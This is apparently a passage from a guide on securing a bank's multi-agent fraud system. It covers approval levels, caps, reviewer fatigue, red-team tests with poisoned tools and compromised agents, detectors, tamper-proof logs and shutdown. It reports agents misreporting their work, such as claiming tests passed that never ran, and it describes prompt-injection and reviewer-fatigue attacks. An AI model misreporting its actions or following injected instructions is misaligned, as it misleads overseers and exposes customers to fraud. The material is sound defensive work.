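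Under the ban on single-source releases, the bank's own payment history counts as a second source. A fraudster who controls 20 customer accounts could use each to pay €5 to his own new shop, €100 in total, and never dispute the payments. The bank's records would accurately show 20 customers and no complaints. The bank can make this harder by requiring older payments, larger amounts and customers with no connection to one another, but it can't make it impossible, because the monitor can confirm what the records contain but not why the customers paid.

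## Deciding which actions need human approval

Each release that the bank's policy monitor sends to a person takes staff time and keeps a customer waiting, and a tired reviewer may still approve a fraudulent payment. The bank therefore has to decide in advance which actions a person should review.

### Four levels for the bank's actions

The bank gives every action one of four levels. An *automatic* action needs only the monitor's usual checks. An action that is *automatic within a cap* also runs without a person, but only up to a limit on its number or value. An action *approved by a person* waits until a staff member approves it. An action *never available to an agent* has no function or permission behind it, so no instruction can trigger it.

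The level depends on the value at stake, whether the bank can undo the action, its effect on the customer and the time available. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend automated policy for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or uncertain ones. The settings below are invented.

| Action | Value at stake | Can the bank undo it? | Effect on the customer | Time available | Level |
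|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read records in the open case | None directly | Leaks, no | Loss of privacy if misused | Seconds | Automatic |
| Look up the merchant | None directly | Yes, by ignoring the reply | None | Seconds | Automatic |
| Hold a payment for up to 24 hours | The cost of delay | Yes | Late rent or wages | Minutes | Automatic, up to 40 an hour |
| Release up to $500 with a risk score of 50 or less | Up to $500 | Only if the receiving bank returns the money | Possible loss | Minutes | Automatic, up to 20 an hour |
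| Make any other release | The whole payment | Only if the receiving bank returns the money | Possibly a large loss | Up to 24 hours | Approved by a person |
| Extend a hold beyond 24 hours | The cost of delay | Yes, but not its consequences | Possibly serious | Hours | Approved by a person |
| Correct a payee's account number | The whole payment | Only before release | Money may go to a stranger | Hours | Approved by a person |
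| Change the alert threshold | All later payments | The setting, yes; missed payments, no | Affects every customer | Days | Never |
| Change the caps, policies or logs | All later payments | Partly | Affects every customer | Days | Never |

These levels should not depend only on how much money an action moves. Changing the alert threshold moves no money, but it affects every later payment and is never urgent, so staff can do it through their ordinary procedures. Taking this action away from the agents is safer than requiring approval, because nobody can trick a reviewer into approving a request that the agents cannot make. Any action missing from the table should be unavailable until someone gives it a level.

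### AWS's four scopes of agency

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* classifies whole systems instead of single actions. It uses a meeting scheduler as its example.

| Scope | What the system can do | AWS's example | Closest match at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | A person starts it, and it can only read and recommend | Finds free times but cannot book | An analyst asks about a payment |
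| 2. Prescribed agency | A person starts it and must approve every change | Asks for approval before sending invitations | An analyst has the agents prepare a release, then approves it |
| 3. Supervised agency | A person starts it, and it then acts alone within set bounds | Books the best time without further approval | An analyst starts a batch of cases, which the agents settle within the caps |
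| 4. Full agency | It starts its own work and runs with minimal oversight | Reads in meeting notes that people agreed to meet, then sends invitations | An alert opens a case overnight, and the agents release the payment |

The bank's overnight cases are closest to scope 4 because no person starts them, but some of their releases need approval, as in scope 2. AWS's matrix combines who starts the work with who approves it, while the bank's levels cover only approval. The scopes are still useful for choosing the other safeguards. Requiring approval for large releases doesn't control the small ones, so the bank also needs the behavioural monitoring and automatic containment that AWS recommends for scope 4.

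### Why holds and releases differ

Staff can lift a wrong hold, though perhaps too late for an honest customer's rent, but the bank may never recover the money from a wrong release. The bank can compare the two mistakes with a simple rule. It should hold a payment if

p × L > (1 − p) × H

where p is the probability of fraud, L is the net loss from releasing a fraudulent payment and H is the harm from delaying an honest one. Suppose the payment is $900, and the bank usually recovers 30% of its fraud losses, so L is $630. If a day's delay costs an honest customer $10, the bank should hold the payment when the probability of fraud is above 10 ÷ 640, or about 1.6%. If the delay causes a $70 late-rent penalty, the threshold rises to 70 ÷ 700, or 10%.

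This is why agents can place holds more freely than they can release payments, and why long holds need a person. When the agents reach the cap on releases, further payments should wait for staff. When they reach the cap on holds, any further payments they try to hold should still wait, and the monitor should alert staff that something may be wrong. If those payments went through instead, a fraudster could use up the day's holds with harmless but suspicious-looking payments and then send a fraudulent one.

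### Payments that need an answer in milliseconds

Payment systems often have to respond in milliseconds, and a team of language-model agents takes far longer, so a fixed rule can make the first decision. For example, it could immediately hold any payment over $300 to a new payee. The agents then have minutes to investigate, and if they are slow, the customer waits longer but the money stays on hold.

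This doesn't work for every payment. A shopper at a till cannot wait ten minutes, so the rule has to accept or decline the card by itself, and the agents can only review the payment afterwards. The agents also cannot stop a fraudulent payment that the rule lets through.

Published research gives little support for putting a language model directly in the payment path. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 sources on fraud and investigation. None gave clean figures for the time each decision took, its dollar cost, or the model's calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities match actual outcomes. Most used language models selectively or to support an existing fraud system. Gabani did the survey alone and notes that bank fraud is poorly represented in public research, so banks may have better unpublished figures.

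### The staffing sum and the caps

Suppose the bank's monitoring software raises 20,000 alerts a day. Spending three minutes on each would take staff 1,000 hours, which would require 143 people if each spent seven hours of their shift reviewing. Reviewing only 400 high-risk releases at the same rate would take 20 hours, which three people could cover.

Besides those 20 hours of work, the fraud team has to review the payments that stay on hold. Suppose fixed rules settle most alerts, such as those for small payments to a familiar payee, and 1,440 a day become cases, at the usual 60 an hour. If the agents release 460 payments within the cap and staff review 400 possible releases, 580 payments stay on hold. Reviewing these at three minutes each takes another 29 hours. For the total of 49 hours, the bank needs about seven people a day, and more if reviewers often have to telephone customers.

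The caps limit what the agents can lose without any human involvement. The original estimate of $2.16 million assumed 600 releases an hour at an average of $900. With at most 20 releases an hour and $500 each, over the same four hours, the exposure is

20 × $500 × 4 = $40,000

or one fifty-fourth of the original figure. Most of the reduction comes from the lower rate. The value cap has another advantage, because $500 is a maximum and $900 was only an average, so an attacker can no longer increase the loss by sending larger payments. The policy monitor enforces both caps and counts the releases from every copy of the action agent together.

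The caps do much less to limit slow losses. Two fraudulent releases of $500 an hour for 50 days would cost $1.2 million without reaching the hourly cap. The caps also delay honest customers on busy days. If 50 small payments deserve release in one hour, 30 have to wait for staff or a later hour. Raising the cap to 40 would shorten the queue but double the exposure to $80,000. The $40,000 covers only automatic releases, so a deceived reviewer can still approve a much larger payment.

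### Letting fixed rules choose what people see

The bank could instead ask its agents to send a case to a person whenever they are unsure. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested a Llama 3.3 70B investigation agent with this option on synthetic mobile-money transactions. The agent could look up the transaction, the fraud score from a conventional classifier, the links between accounts, and similar past cases.

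Sharma chose 60 cases with uncertain classifier scores, half of them fraudulent. The agent gave the right verdict in 39 (65.0%), while treating every score of at least 0.5 as fraud was right in 43 (71.7%). A difference of four cases is too small to show that such agents are generally worse than a classifier, but in all eight disagreements, the agent cleared a payment that the classifier had indicated was fraud. Six of those payments were fraudulent.

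The agent gave a coherent explanation each time. In one case, it cleared a large withdrawal through an account that had received money from nine senders, because the transaction looked more like a legitimate past case than a fraudulent one. It never chose to escalate any of the 60 cases.

Sharma then tried a fixed rule that escalated a disagreement only if the classifier's score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. This sent two cases to a person, both agent errors, but missed the other four errors among the disagreements. Escalating all eight disagreements would have caught all six errors and added two unnecessary reviews. Both rules were based on these 60 cases, so they need testing on new ones. The example bank escalates every disagreement, so its €6,400 payment, with a risk score of 71, would go to a person even if it were below the value cap.

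### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests stop reading them carefully, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. The largest recent test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The article argues for replacing most approval requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with an automated check, so the company has a commercial interest in the result.

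Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

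The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose, so the bank's fraud staff should do better than 13.6%. But the decline over a session is a good reason to divide the work among more people. Instead of three people reviewing about 133 releases each, eight could review 50 each. At three minutes per case, each person would work for two and a half hours, and the total would still be 20 hours. Nobody has shown that 50 is the right limit for fraud cases, which take more thought than programming commands.

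Too many requests can also make people switch the control off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not explain what the command would do (some reports fall into both groups). The bank's reviewers should have no "approve all" button.

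Asking for approval less often may help. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to approve individual actions. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but people evidently engage more with a whole plan. The bank can ask once about the outcome of a case instead of about each step.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, citing work by Google DeepMind, warns that attackers may deliberately try to fatigue reviewers. A fraudster could trigger hundreds of harmless alerts before sending the fraudulent payment. Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the system or adding staff when the queue exceeds it. For the bank, this means leaving payments on hold, even if customers complain.

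Reid and colleagues also recommend planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them. The bank could add eight invented fraud cases a day to the 400 real ones and have software block the payment if a reviewer approves one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same proposal and adds that a subtler warning sign is a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise.

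### What an agent's summary leaves out

Even a rested reviewer can make the wrong decision if the only evidence is the agent's own account. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared programming agents' final reports with logs of their actions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. In the 5,115 sessions with both records, the reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions.

The low figure is partly unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a summary has to leave some out. False claims are a bigger problem for a reviewer. One agent reported that all tests had passed when the log contained no test run. Another claimed to have sent its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command. The study has no reliable rate for these errors, because the language model used to check claims agreed poorly with a human reader. The reports also tended to resemble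 the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it.

The study covers only programming agents, but the bank's investigation agent could make the same kind of mistake. For example, it might plan to check the supplier's record and the company register, but find that the register is unavailable. If it still writes "merchant verified against two sources" in its finding, a reviewer who sees only that sentence cannot tell that a check is missing.

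### What a reviewer needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what information helps reviewers catch such problems. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved the recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

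Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
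| The same facts, with the evidence linked to the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the estimated effect ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Reviewers at a bank will see far fewer bad requests than the volunteers did, which makes it harder to stay alert. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so human approval cannot replace the caps and the policy monitor.

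Hossain and colleagues recommend restating the original restriction, showing the exact action, stating its combined consequence in one place, and linking each claim to evidence, with any gaps visible. For the €6,400 payment, the bank's screen could show:

- **Rule:** "A release needs confirmation of the payee from a source other than one outside supplier."
- **Action:** the amount, the customer and the receiving account, which the software reads from the payment system.
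- **Consequence:** "€6,400 will go to a shop this customer has never paid. One supplier's record is the only evidence in its favour."
- **Evidence:** the supplier's original reply, the risk score of 71 with its reasons, and the note "Company register: not checked".

The software should fill in these fields from its own records rather than from the agent's finding, and show the path from the supplier's reply to the proposed release. In Hossain and colleagues' study, when a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the linked screen and 7 of 30 with the log.

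Even on a clear screen, a reviewer cannot tell that a record is false, so they also need to be able to check it another way, such as by looking at the company register or calling the customer on a number the bank already has. "Ask for more evidence" should be as easy to choose as "approve" or "reject".

The bank should judge a new review screen by how many planted cases reviewers catch with it, because reviewers' confidence can be misleading. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find agents' errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

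### EU rules on automated decisions and fraud detection

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

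For the bank, this matters more for holds than for releases, since a release carries out what the customer requested. A ten-minute hold is unlikely to count as a significant effect, but blocking someone's rent or wages for days might. Sending long holds to a person reduces the legal risk as well as the harm, provided the reviewer examines the case and has the authority to lift the hold. If the reviewer approves everything in five seconds, the bank has a weak argument that a person made the decision.

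The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, describes the current rule as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposed change. The bank should plan around the existing rule unless a final law changes it.

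The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that build or use "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The example bank's system only investigates payments, so it probably falls outside the credit category. If the bank also used the system's risk scores to set customers' credit limits, the exception would not cover that use.

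According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's draft guidelines give no such exception for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. An insurer that combined fraud detection with pricing would have a high-risk system unless the fraud function was a separate system with its own purpose.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The duties for standalone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Even if the bank's system is not high-risk, the GDPR would still apply, so a customer whose wages the bank blocks could still have a right to human review.

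## Testing the limits, monitoring the agents and stopping them

The bank has cut its agents' tools and permissions, put a policy monitor in front of the payment system and left the larger releases to people. But one wrong setting could leave the old exposure in place unnoticed, so the engineers have to attack the system before a fraudster does. All figures for the bank are still invented.

### A test copy with no real money

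The engineers build a copy of the whole system with invented customers, a ledger that moves no money and a merchant-lookup server they control. The models, prompts, permissions and policies must match those in the live system, because results from different settings may not apply to it.

*When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned MCP tools, offers a model for the test set-up. It runs attacks in isolated containers with dummy sensitive files, using a malicious server that provides 32 poisoned tools alongside legitimate ones. Scripts collect the changed files and logs, which people check to confirm whether an attack worked. The bank should also judge each test by what reached the ledger or left the network, not by the agents' own reports.

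The test server then imitates each way in which a malicious tool can cause harm.

| Version of the lookup tool | What it does | What counts as harm | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Returns correct records and keeps a copy of every request | A customer's details reach the test server | The bank's own lookup function, which sends only the shop's name |
| Liar | Gives a three-week-old shop a clean six-year history | The payment to that shop goes out | The ban on releases that rest on one supplier |
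| Instructor | Puts orders to the model in its description or its replies | Extra data leaves, or a payment goes out | The fixed reply format, which keeps the supplier's text from the model |
| False helper | Offers to "validate" another supplier's records and alters them | The altered record counts as a second source | The list of allowed functions |
| Late changer | Works correctly for 50 calls, then lies about one shop | The payment to that shop goes out | The ban on releases that rest on one supplier |

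The engineers detect data theft by giving one invented customer a phone number that appears nowhere else. If that number reaches the test server, the data leaked.

The bank should first run each attack with the limits switched off, because an attack that fails without them cannot test them. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) show that a failed attack can be misleading. They ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models in 12 configurations, most of them frameworks for building agents. Attacks succeeded in 16.6% of runs with the framework Pydantic AI, compared with 22.9% overall. But in 250 of its runs, Pydantic AI rejected the malicious tool only because its name matched that of a legitimate tool, before any model read the description. An attacker could avoid this by choosing another name. The bank should therefore record which limit stopped each attack,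 then switch that limit off and see whether another limit stops the attack.

### Compromising one agent at a time

The engineers next take over each agent in turn by rewriting its instructions. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used this method on teams of four agents. When one agent in a team with a central orchestrator sabotaged the work, the attack succeeded in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. The ten models are old, but engineers can still use the method for testing.

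At the bank, a compromised retrieval agent could invent a clean account history, and a compromised scoring agent could rate every payment at 5 out of 100. The investigation agent could recommend releasing every payment. The orchestrator could skip the investigation and claim that a manager had approved the payment, and the action agent could try to release payments from other cases. Before each test, the engineers write down the worst result that the agent's permissions should allow. If the agent does something worse, the inventory or the permissions contain a mistake.

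For every configuration, the bank measures the share of attacks that complete a harmful action, the share of legitimate cases that the agents complete correctly, and the share of honest payments that the agents wrongly hold. The last two measures need a large set of ordinary cases, including awkward ones such as a customer whose relative manages the account. Without these cases, a system that held every payment would get a perfect security score.

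A single combined score can hide this problem. Kavathekar and colleagues combine safety and completion of harmless tasks in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. In one configuration, the small Llama-3.1-8B model scored 80.7 and GPT-4o scored 52.1, although GPT-4o completed more of the harmless tasks (85% against 72%). They attribute Llama's result largely to its more frequent refusals. The bank should keep its measures separate, because a stolen payment and a delayed one cost different amounts.

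### What no failures in 300 trials means

Suppose the bank runs 300 attacks with all its limits on and none succeeds. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

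The test therefore rules out rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 600 attempts an hour succeeds about six times. If each success releases $500, the bank could lose up to $3,000 an hour. The cap of 20 automatic releases an hour counts honest and fraudulent payments together, so it might block some of the six, but the bank could not rely on it to block them all. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

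The calculation also assumes that each trial adds new information. If the engineers run 30 different attacks ten times each, they may effectively have closer to 30 trials than 300. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their entire experiment, 93.5% of the runs gave the same verdict as before. If repeated attacks at the bank always gave the same result, the upper bound after 30 distinct attacks would be about 9.5%.

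An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption of independence more seriously, by changing the wording after each refusal and reusing an attack once it works. Once the attacker has found one that works, the success rate can be close to 100%, whatever the average was in the bank's tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate their policies. On a subset of the challenge, the success rate for most models was close to 100% within ten queries.

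A fixed set of test attacks also goes out of date. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, warn that adaptive attacks can easily bypass defences previously reported to stop every attack. They cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which included a contest where people attacked five defences. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge.

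The bank can hire testers on similar terms and show them its policies, thresholds and earlier refusals. Automated attacks are still useful for retesting after every change to a model, prompt or tool, but the bank doesn't need very many of them. In *Guarding the Age of Agents*, a talk on agent security, Li (2025) reports that adding more attack algorithms to a diverse set of about 15 barely raised the success rate. That suggests a limit to what more automation of the same sort can find, which is a reason to spend the rest of the budget on human testers.

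### What current benchmarks test

Published benchmarks can help the bank choose a model and collect ideas for attacks. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of financial tasks, is the closest to the bank's work. Its 31 scenarios include payments, lending and anti-money-laundering checks, and the agents can change the databases they work with. An attack succeeds only if it triggers one of 107 predefined weaknesses, such as a fraudulent approval or a violation hidden from the audit log.

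| Benchmark | What it tests | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Kavathekar and colleagues, 2025 | Instructions hidden in what a team of agents reads, ten older models | Average of 27.4% with a central orchestrator, 56.4% with agents in a fixed order |
| *FinVault*, January 2026 | 856 attacks on financial agents, ten models | 6.7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 50.0% (Qwen3-Max) |
| Dziemian and colleagues, March 2026 | About 272,000 attempts by 464 people, 13 models | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
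| Shaikh and Montaruli, November 2026 | Malicious MCP tools, 18 models | 0.4% (Claude Fable 5) to 49.7% (Amazon Nova Pro) |

The rates are not comparable. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 6.7% of the financial attacks but 12.5% of Shaikh and Montaruli's. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the rate also depended on the participants, who varied in experience and could switch freely between scenarios and anonymised models. Most attacks in the competition had to achieve the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The bank could usefully copy this requirement, because its reviewers read the agents' findings.

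Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment is the most informative about malicious tools because it used recent models and let them carry out their calls. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. Nine of the 12 configurations had overall success rates between 23% and 26%, and none contained a deliberate check on tool descriptions. Recognising an attack didn't always stop a model from carrying it out. In four of the ten runs where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it called the text a prompt injection but still sent the data.

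The attacks counted as successful also varied in seriousness. Of the 2,113 successful attacks, 255 delivered the planted secret to the attacker's server and another 487 contacted the server without delivering it. In the remaining 65%, the agent made the harmful call, but the test often had nothing that could carry it out and send data. The bank should count attempted and completed releases separately, because only a completed release shows that every limit failed.

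The *FinVault* results show why a low success rate per attack offers little reassurance. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted 93.3% of attacks, but at least one of eight attack techniques worked against 26.2% of the weaknesses. If the attempts had been independent, that share would have been about 43%. The lower figure suggests that some weaknesses are open to several techniques and many to none. An attacker who finds a weakness that is open to attack can keep exploiting it.

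These attacks come mainly through the user's request, whereas the danger to the example bank comes from a supplier's records. The benchmark's business categories are also rough. It lists the onboarding of payment merchants under credit and the review of international transfers under securities, so its separate rate for "payments" covers only part of what a bank would call payments. None of the four benchmarks measures how often a plausible false merchant record leads a chain of agents to release money without a policy monitor stopping them, so the bank can find this out only by running its own test.

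### Detecting suspicious patterns

The policy monitor blocks only what its rules forbid, so a harmful action that breaks no rule goes through. A detector instead looks for unusual patterns across many actions, as banks already do with customers' payments.

*A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, May 2026) applies the same idea to agents. Its detector runs after the model proposes an action and before the software carries it out. It calculates 42 features of the session so far, such as how many of the last three actions were risky, whether an email recipient is new, and how many steps separate reading a sensitive file from sending a message. XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees, turns these features into a risk score. The detector then compares the score with two thresholds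 to determine whether to allow, restrict or block the action.

Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 synthetic interactions from templates and set aside 2,400 for testing, half of them attacks. They scored the detector at each step of an interaction. It flagged 66% of the steps in attacks (its recall), and 90% of its flags were right (its precision). They don't report accuracy, but it would be about 79% if half the steps came from attacks. The detector prevented 92% of the attacks from reaching their goal, which is higher than its recall because one flag in time can stop a whole attack.

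The detector took 4.6 milliseconds per check on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough to check every payment. Detectors that used a small language model on a graphics card took about 43 milliseconds. A keyword filter took only 0.4 milliseconds and stopped 68% of the attacks without a false alarm on this data.

The synthetic data cannot show whether the detector would work at a bank. The researchers chose four attack patterns and then built features suited to them, such as a measure of bursts for the "staged burst" attack. A real attacker may use none of these patterns. Behaviour generated from templates is also tidier than that of honest customers and overworked staff, so false alarms could be much more common in practice. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data cannot reflect the full variety of real attacks.

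*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a system from Visa and George Mason University, draws each run as a graph in which agents and tools are points and their messages and calls are arrows. It checks each point for behaviour outside its role and each arrow for suspicious content. It also compares whole paths with a library of known attacks, which a language model drafts and security staff revise.

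At the bank, this could reveal a case that went straight from the orchestrator to the action agent without an investigation. The false "all clear" would be harder to catch because it follows the same path as an honest case. He and colleagues met the same problem in one of their two case studies, an email assistant. Its attack paths overlapped with normal ones, so they had to rely on content checks.

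He and colleagues report catching the attacks they staged in both case studies but give no detection or false-alarm rate, so the work demonstrates a design without showing how well it performs. They also assume that no attacker can compromise the monitoring agent. They acknowledge that this agent, because it relies on language models, can invent things or be misled by hostile text, just as the agents it watches can.

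### The false-alarm sum

Like a judge model, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the bank's agents take 50,000 actions a day, of which 5 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- true alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- false alarms: 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At three minutes each, checking the alarms would take staff about 25 hours a day and tire them as much as too many approval requests would.

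Raising detection from 90% to 99% would add about one true alarm every two days and remove no false ones, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 450 false alarms a day. The next table applies the same calculation to published detectors. The rates for the two guard models, language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, come from *FinVault*. The false-alarm rate for Yu and colleagues' detector is based on the assumed even split of steps described above. All three detectors were tested on other tasks, so the results indicate only the scale of the problem.

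| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's assumption | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 500 |
| The same with fewer false alarms | 90% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 50 |
| Yu and colleagues | 66% | 7.3% | 3.3 | About 3,700 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.2% | 1.1 | About 6,100 |
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% | 3.1 | About 15,000 |

Yu and colleagues measured a precision of 90%, but it would fall to about 0.1% at the bank, simply because half of their test sessions were attacks and almost none of the bank's actions are attacks.

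The bank could send staff only the actions that both of two detectors flag. If the detectors erred independently, each with the assumed rates, false alarms would fall to about 5 a day and true alarms only to about 4. But two detectors that read the same log will often make the same mistakes, so the second should use different evidence. For example, one could examine the agents' sequence of calls and the other compare the merchant with a company register.

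The bank can place an invented customer in its live database and make sure that no genuine case ever involves her. An alarm on her record will almost always be right, because anyone who requests it is either attacking the system or using a faulty function. Staff should investigate at once.

Slow losses need a different method, since two fraudulent releases an hour look like normal business. Staff can check 20 random automatic releases a day against a source other than the supplier. If 48 of the day's 460 automatic releases are fraudulent, the sample has about an 89% chance of including at least one, rising to about 99% over two days. At $500 each, the fraudulent releases would cost $48,000 over two days, compared with $1.2 million over 50 days. The method works only if staff recognise the fraud.

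### Keeping logs out of the agents' reach

All of this depends on accurate records. An agent that can edit its log can hide a harmful action from the detector and from investigators. This can happen without an attacker, since METR found altered records in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

The agent's own software is a poor place to record events, even when nobody tampers with it. Shaikh and Montaruli found that several frameworks replaced tool names with codes in their transcripts, so they also needed the malicious server's log to avoid missing some attacks. At the bank, the policy monitor, the tool servers and the payment system should each write their own log entries, with permission to add new entries but not to change or delete old ones. The agents should have no account on the computer that stores these entries.

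Each entry can also include a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the bank should copy the latest hash to a separate system every minute. The hashes can reveal changes to an entry, but not whether it was false when the software wrote it.

Monitoring tools for agents are still new. In *numbat*, an article for the SANS Internet Storm Center, McRee (2026) argues that monitoring lags behind what agents can do, even at the companies that build them. The article describes numbat, an open-source program from Perplexity AI that records agents' actions and checks them against detection rules. It can package evidence with a list of hashes so investigators can later confirm that nobody has changed the files since. By default, however, it writes its records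 to a folder belonging to the user. An agent running under the same account could probably edit the records before anyone packages them, so a bank would need to send them elsewhere immediately.

### Stopping the agents

The bank should decide in advance who can stop the agents and on what evidence. The night-shift fraud analyst needs this authority because losses continue while the analyst looks for a manager. An unnecessary stop causes some delay and overtime, but it usually costs the bank much less than a late one.

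To stop the agents, the analyst first revokes their credentials at the payment system and the databases. Telling the agents to stop is unreliable because the model may not follow the instruction, and shutting down one copy may cause the software to start another. Waiting for the credentials to expire would leave them valid for up to 15 minutes. The analyst must also revoke any credentials the agents passed on and block new ones. The monitor then cancels unused approvals so that an automatic retry cannot release a payment later.

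Speed matters because the duration is one of the three terms in the exposure formula. With the caps in place, four hours of misuse could cost $40,000. If staff stop the agents within ten minutes of the first bad release, the exposure is

20 × $500 × 1/6 ≈ $1,667

The bank should practise this in the test copy and measure how long the payment system keeps accepting calls from an agent. A drill may show that a database connection stays open after someone revokes the password used to open it.

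Next, the engineers disable the suspicious tool. They block its network address and remove its description from every agent's input. They keep a copy of the tool, its description and its recent replies as evidence.

Payments keep arriving in the meantime, so the bank falls back on fixed rules that use neither the agents nor the tool. The rules can release small payments to familiar payees and hold everything else for staff. Staff must now review the 460 payments a day that the agents would have released, which adds 23 hours of daily work at three minutes per payment. The bank therefore needs a list of people it can call in, or customers will wait longer.

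### Finding and repairing the damage

Staff then compare the payment ledger, which records the money that moved, with the monitor's log of approvals. They should start from the last time the bank knows the tool was working correctly, which may be weeks before the alarm.

| What staff find | Likely meaning | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A release with no approval | Someone or something bypassed the monitor | Try to recall the payment and find the other route |
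| One approval with two releases | A retry paid twice | Recall the second payment |
| A different amount or account | The payment tool or someone with access changed the transaction | Recall the payment and disable the payment tool |
| An approval with no release | The payment failed or is still waiting | Cancel the approval and check the queue |
| A release that matches its approval | The monitor allowed it, perhaps on false evidence | Check the evidence again |

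Suppose the ledger shows 47 automatic releases since the tool last worked correctly, and the log shows 45 approvals. The two extra releases are the most urgent, because the route around the monitor may still be open. But matching records don't prove that the other 45 are safe, because a payment released on the false "all clear" would appear among them as properly approved.

The bank therefore reopens every case that used the tool's replies during that period, including cases that reused an earlier finding without calling the tool again. Staff start with released payments, because money gets harder to recover as the fraudster moves it on. They then check the holds, because a malicious tool may also have blocked honest shops and their customers. Staff must remove any note based on the tool's replies from the shared files before the agents restart. If customers' data leaked, the bank must also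 tell them what the supplier received and warn them about callers who claim to be from the bank.

Before restarting, the engineers add the attack to the test copy and confirm that the repaired system stops it. They issue new credentials and begin with a lower cap, perhaps 5 automatic releases an hour, while staff check each release against the ledger.
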